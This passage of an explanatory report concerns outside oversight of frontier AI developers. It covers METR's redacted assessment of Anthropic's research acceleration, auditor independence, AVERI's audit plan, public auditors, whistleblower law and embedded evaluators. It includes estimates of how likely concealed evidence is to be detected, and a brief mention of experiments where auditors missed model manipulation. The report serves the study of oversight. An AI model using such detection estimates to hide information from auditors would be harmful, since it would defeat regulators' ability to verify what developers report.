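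Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. The repeat measurements might have been enough without the central fund, or the higher fee might have given auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped in their own right, but this evidence is weaker because it did not come from the random assignment. A regulator that copied only the central fund would not know whether it had chosen the part that worked.

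An AI regulator could copy all the measures used in Gujarat. With only 30-odd developers to supervise, it could charge each of them a fee, keep a list of approved auditors and draw one at random for every audit. A second reader could then recheck a random fifth of the 165 conversations. If the auditor had concealed three cases, the second reader would have about a 49% chance of finding at least one of them, after little more than half an hour's reading. An auditor who did this in four audits would have only about a 7% chance of going undetected in all of them. Repeat checks should work better here than in Gujarat, because the text of a conversation stays the same once its hash is deposited, whereas pollution varies from week to week.

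### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

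METR saw a good deal of information that outsiders never see. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and the date each model became available to most employees. The dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

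Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of them gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

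Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

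Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. His argument is plausible, since a rival would want to know what makes research faster. But it is a reason not to publish the evidence, and hardly a reason to withhold it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

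Anthropic also narrowed the investigation while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report this but could not require Anthropic to continue the check.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access did expose a weakness in something that Anthropic had already told the public. In its risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Two is an important number for Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. (Cotra works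 at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

METR had also read the private version of the risk report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

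In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

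The August sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not plainly false, but like the invented reviewers' figure of 40, it left out the fact that would have changed how people read it. A reader who saw only the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off. Readers could not have found the omission by doing arithmetic on the published figures, and METR found it only because Anthropic had let it read both versions.

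### How independent is METR?

AP (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had disputed that description in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

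METR's record is better than this suggests. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, agreeing that the risk was very low but calling the report's evidence inadequate. For example, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This criticism did not end the relationship. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

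The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power halfway through the review, which a bank cannot do with part of its supervisor's examination. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and outsiders cannot know which criticisms it might have softened for that reason. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

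Someone other than the company's managers could also commission the review. When the August report came out, *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not used it. The trustees, who elect most of the board, are still part of the company's structure, but they did not write the August report.

### Google as developer and host

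In the double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google developed the model being tested and owned the machine. Google had no say in the grading, but the evaluators had to take parts of the set-up on trust.

There is no sign that Google abused this position, and it had little to gain from doing so because the pilot's technical report gave no scores. It would have more to gain in an official test, where a bad result could shut the company out of a market. Running the test on another company's cloud would remove the conflict of interest, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its model's weights.

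One of the evaluators, AVERI, also had a minor link to the company. *The Launch of AVERI*, by co-founder Brundage, disclosed that Google DeepMind and four other AI companies had offered the institute free use of their models. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of leading AI companies, although no single donor provides most of its money. An offer of free model use seems unlikely to sway an evaluator, but disclosing it lets readers judge for themselves.

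### AVERI's plan for a profession of auditors

AVERI aims to make outside audits of leading AI companies normal, like financial audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several protections against auditors becoming dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the board that has inspected American financial auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

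The plan also deals with control over publication. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. If METR's assessment had been handled this way, Anthropic could have kept its methods from competitors while still disclosing them to officials.

The plan is less specific about who pays. Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study, but their main recommendations stop short of the random assignment and central payment that the Gujarat plants had to accept. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out audits, including METR, so they have a professional interest in audits becoming more common.

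The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible, so a regulator that suspects a developer of lying needs a kind of audit that does not exist.

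### The case for public auditors

A government auditor does not depend on the developer for income, and the law can give it access that the developer cannot withdraw. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the checking in nine high-risk auditing regimes, mainly in the US. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the information was sensitive, checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and an accident could hurt outsiders. In aviation, officials help to design the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

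Advanced AI looks more like aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle tests that don't need this access, as well as audits of management and security.

The study describes who audits but did not measure whether public auditors catch more problems. Public auditors have interests of their own, which seems to be why American local governments' air monitors tended to stop at times that suited those governments. A government that wants its national AI company to beat competitors might also prefer not to find many problems. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing might take hundreds of staff in the EU or the US, while the EU AI Office's enforcement unit started with 36.

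### Employees who know the answer is wrong

Employees may know that an answer is false before any auditor arrives. In the invented case, an engineer knows that the search covered only nine days, and whoever deleted the 360 conversations knows that too.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers and contractors who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if they turn out to be wrong. They may go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has an online channel for anonymous reports. If the employer then dismisses or demotes them, it must prove it had another reason. For people who go to the press, the protection applies only in narrower circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

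California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. The analyst who counted the 40 conversations might not qualify, and the false count might not concern a catastrophic risk. A separate California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of state or federal law, but a misleading letter to the European Commission may violate neither. An analyst in San Francisco could still write to the AI Office, but might struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

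Secrecy agreements can silence people even when they are unenforceable, because few employees want to test them in court. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

A company can also limit how many people know that an answer is false. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is then about 10% if two people know and about 40% if ten do. Deterring a developer that expected to pay €130 million if caught would require a detection risk of 38%, so about ten people would have to know. Real colleagues influence one another, which probably makes silence more likely than in this example.

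A tip can show an auditor where to look, though it is rarely proof. If the engineer says the search missed the slower archive, the auditor can draw all 165 conversations from that archive.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

An evaluator who worked at the developer's offices might hear about the nine-day search while it was happening. Members of the US Congress have proposed roughly this arrangement in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The draft would write into law the kind of access that Anthropic now grants METR voluntarily, and a developer presumably could not cancel an awkward line of enquiry as Anthropic did.

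Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. In their experiments, auditors who saw only a model's final answers could not detect manipulation at all, which is a reason to embed at least some evaluators.

Supervision can go wrong even in banking, the precedent that Amodei chose. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its supervision of large banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, even though they were public officials with legal powers and the banks did not pay their salaries. People who work in the same building as those they examine come to rely on them for explanations, and some will hope to work for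 them. That temptation is probably stronger in AI, because the companies pay far more than governments do and few other employers need the same skills.

Congress could require evaluators to move to another company every couple of years and to wait before taking a job at any company they had examined. It could also adopt the repeat measurements used in Gujarat. Embedded evaluators would grade the flagged conversations on site, and a second team based outside the company would regrade a random fifth of them without knowing the first grades.
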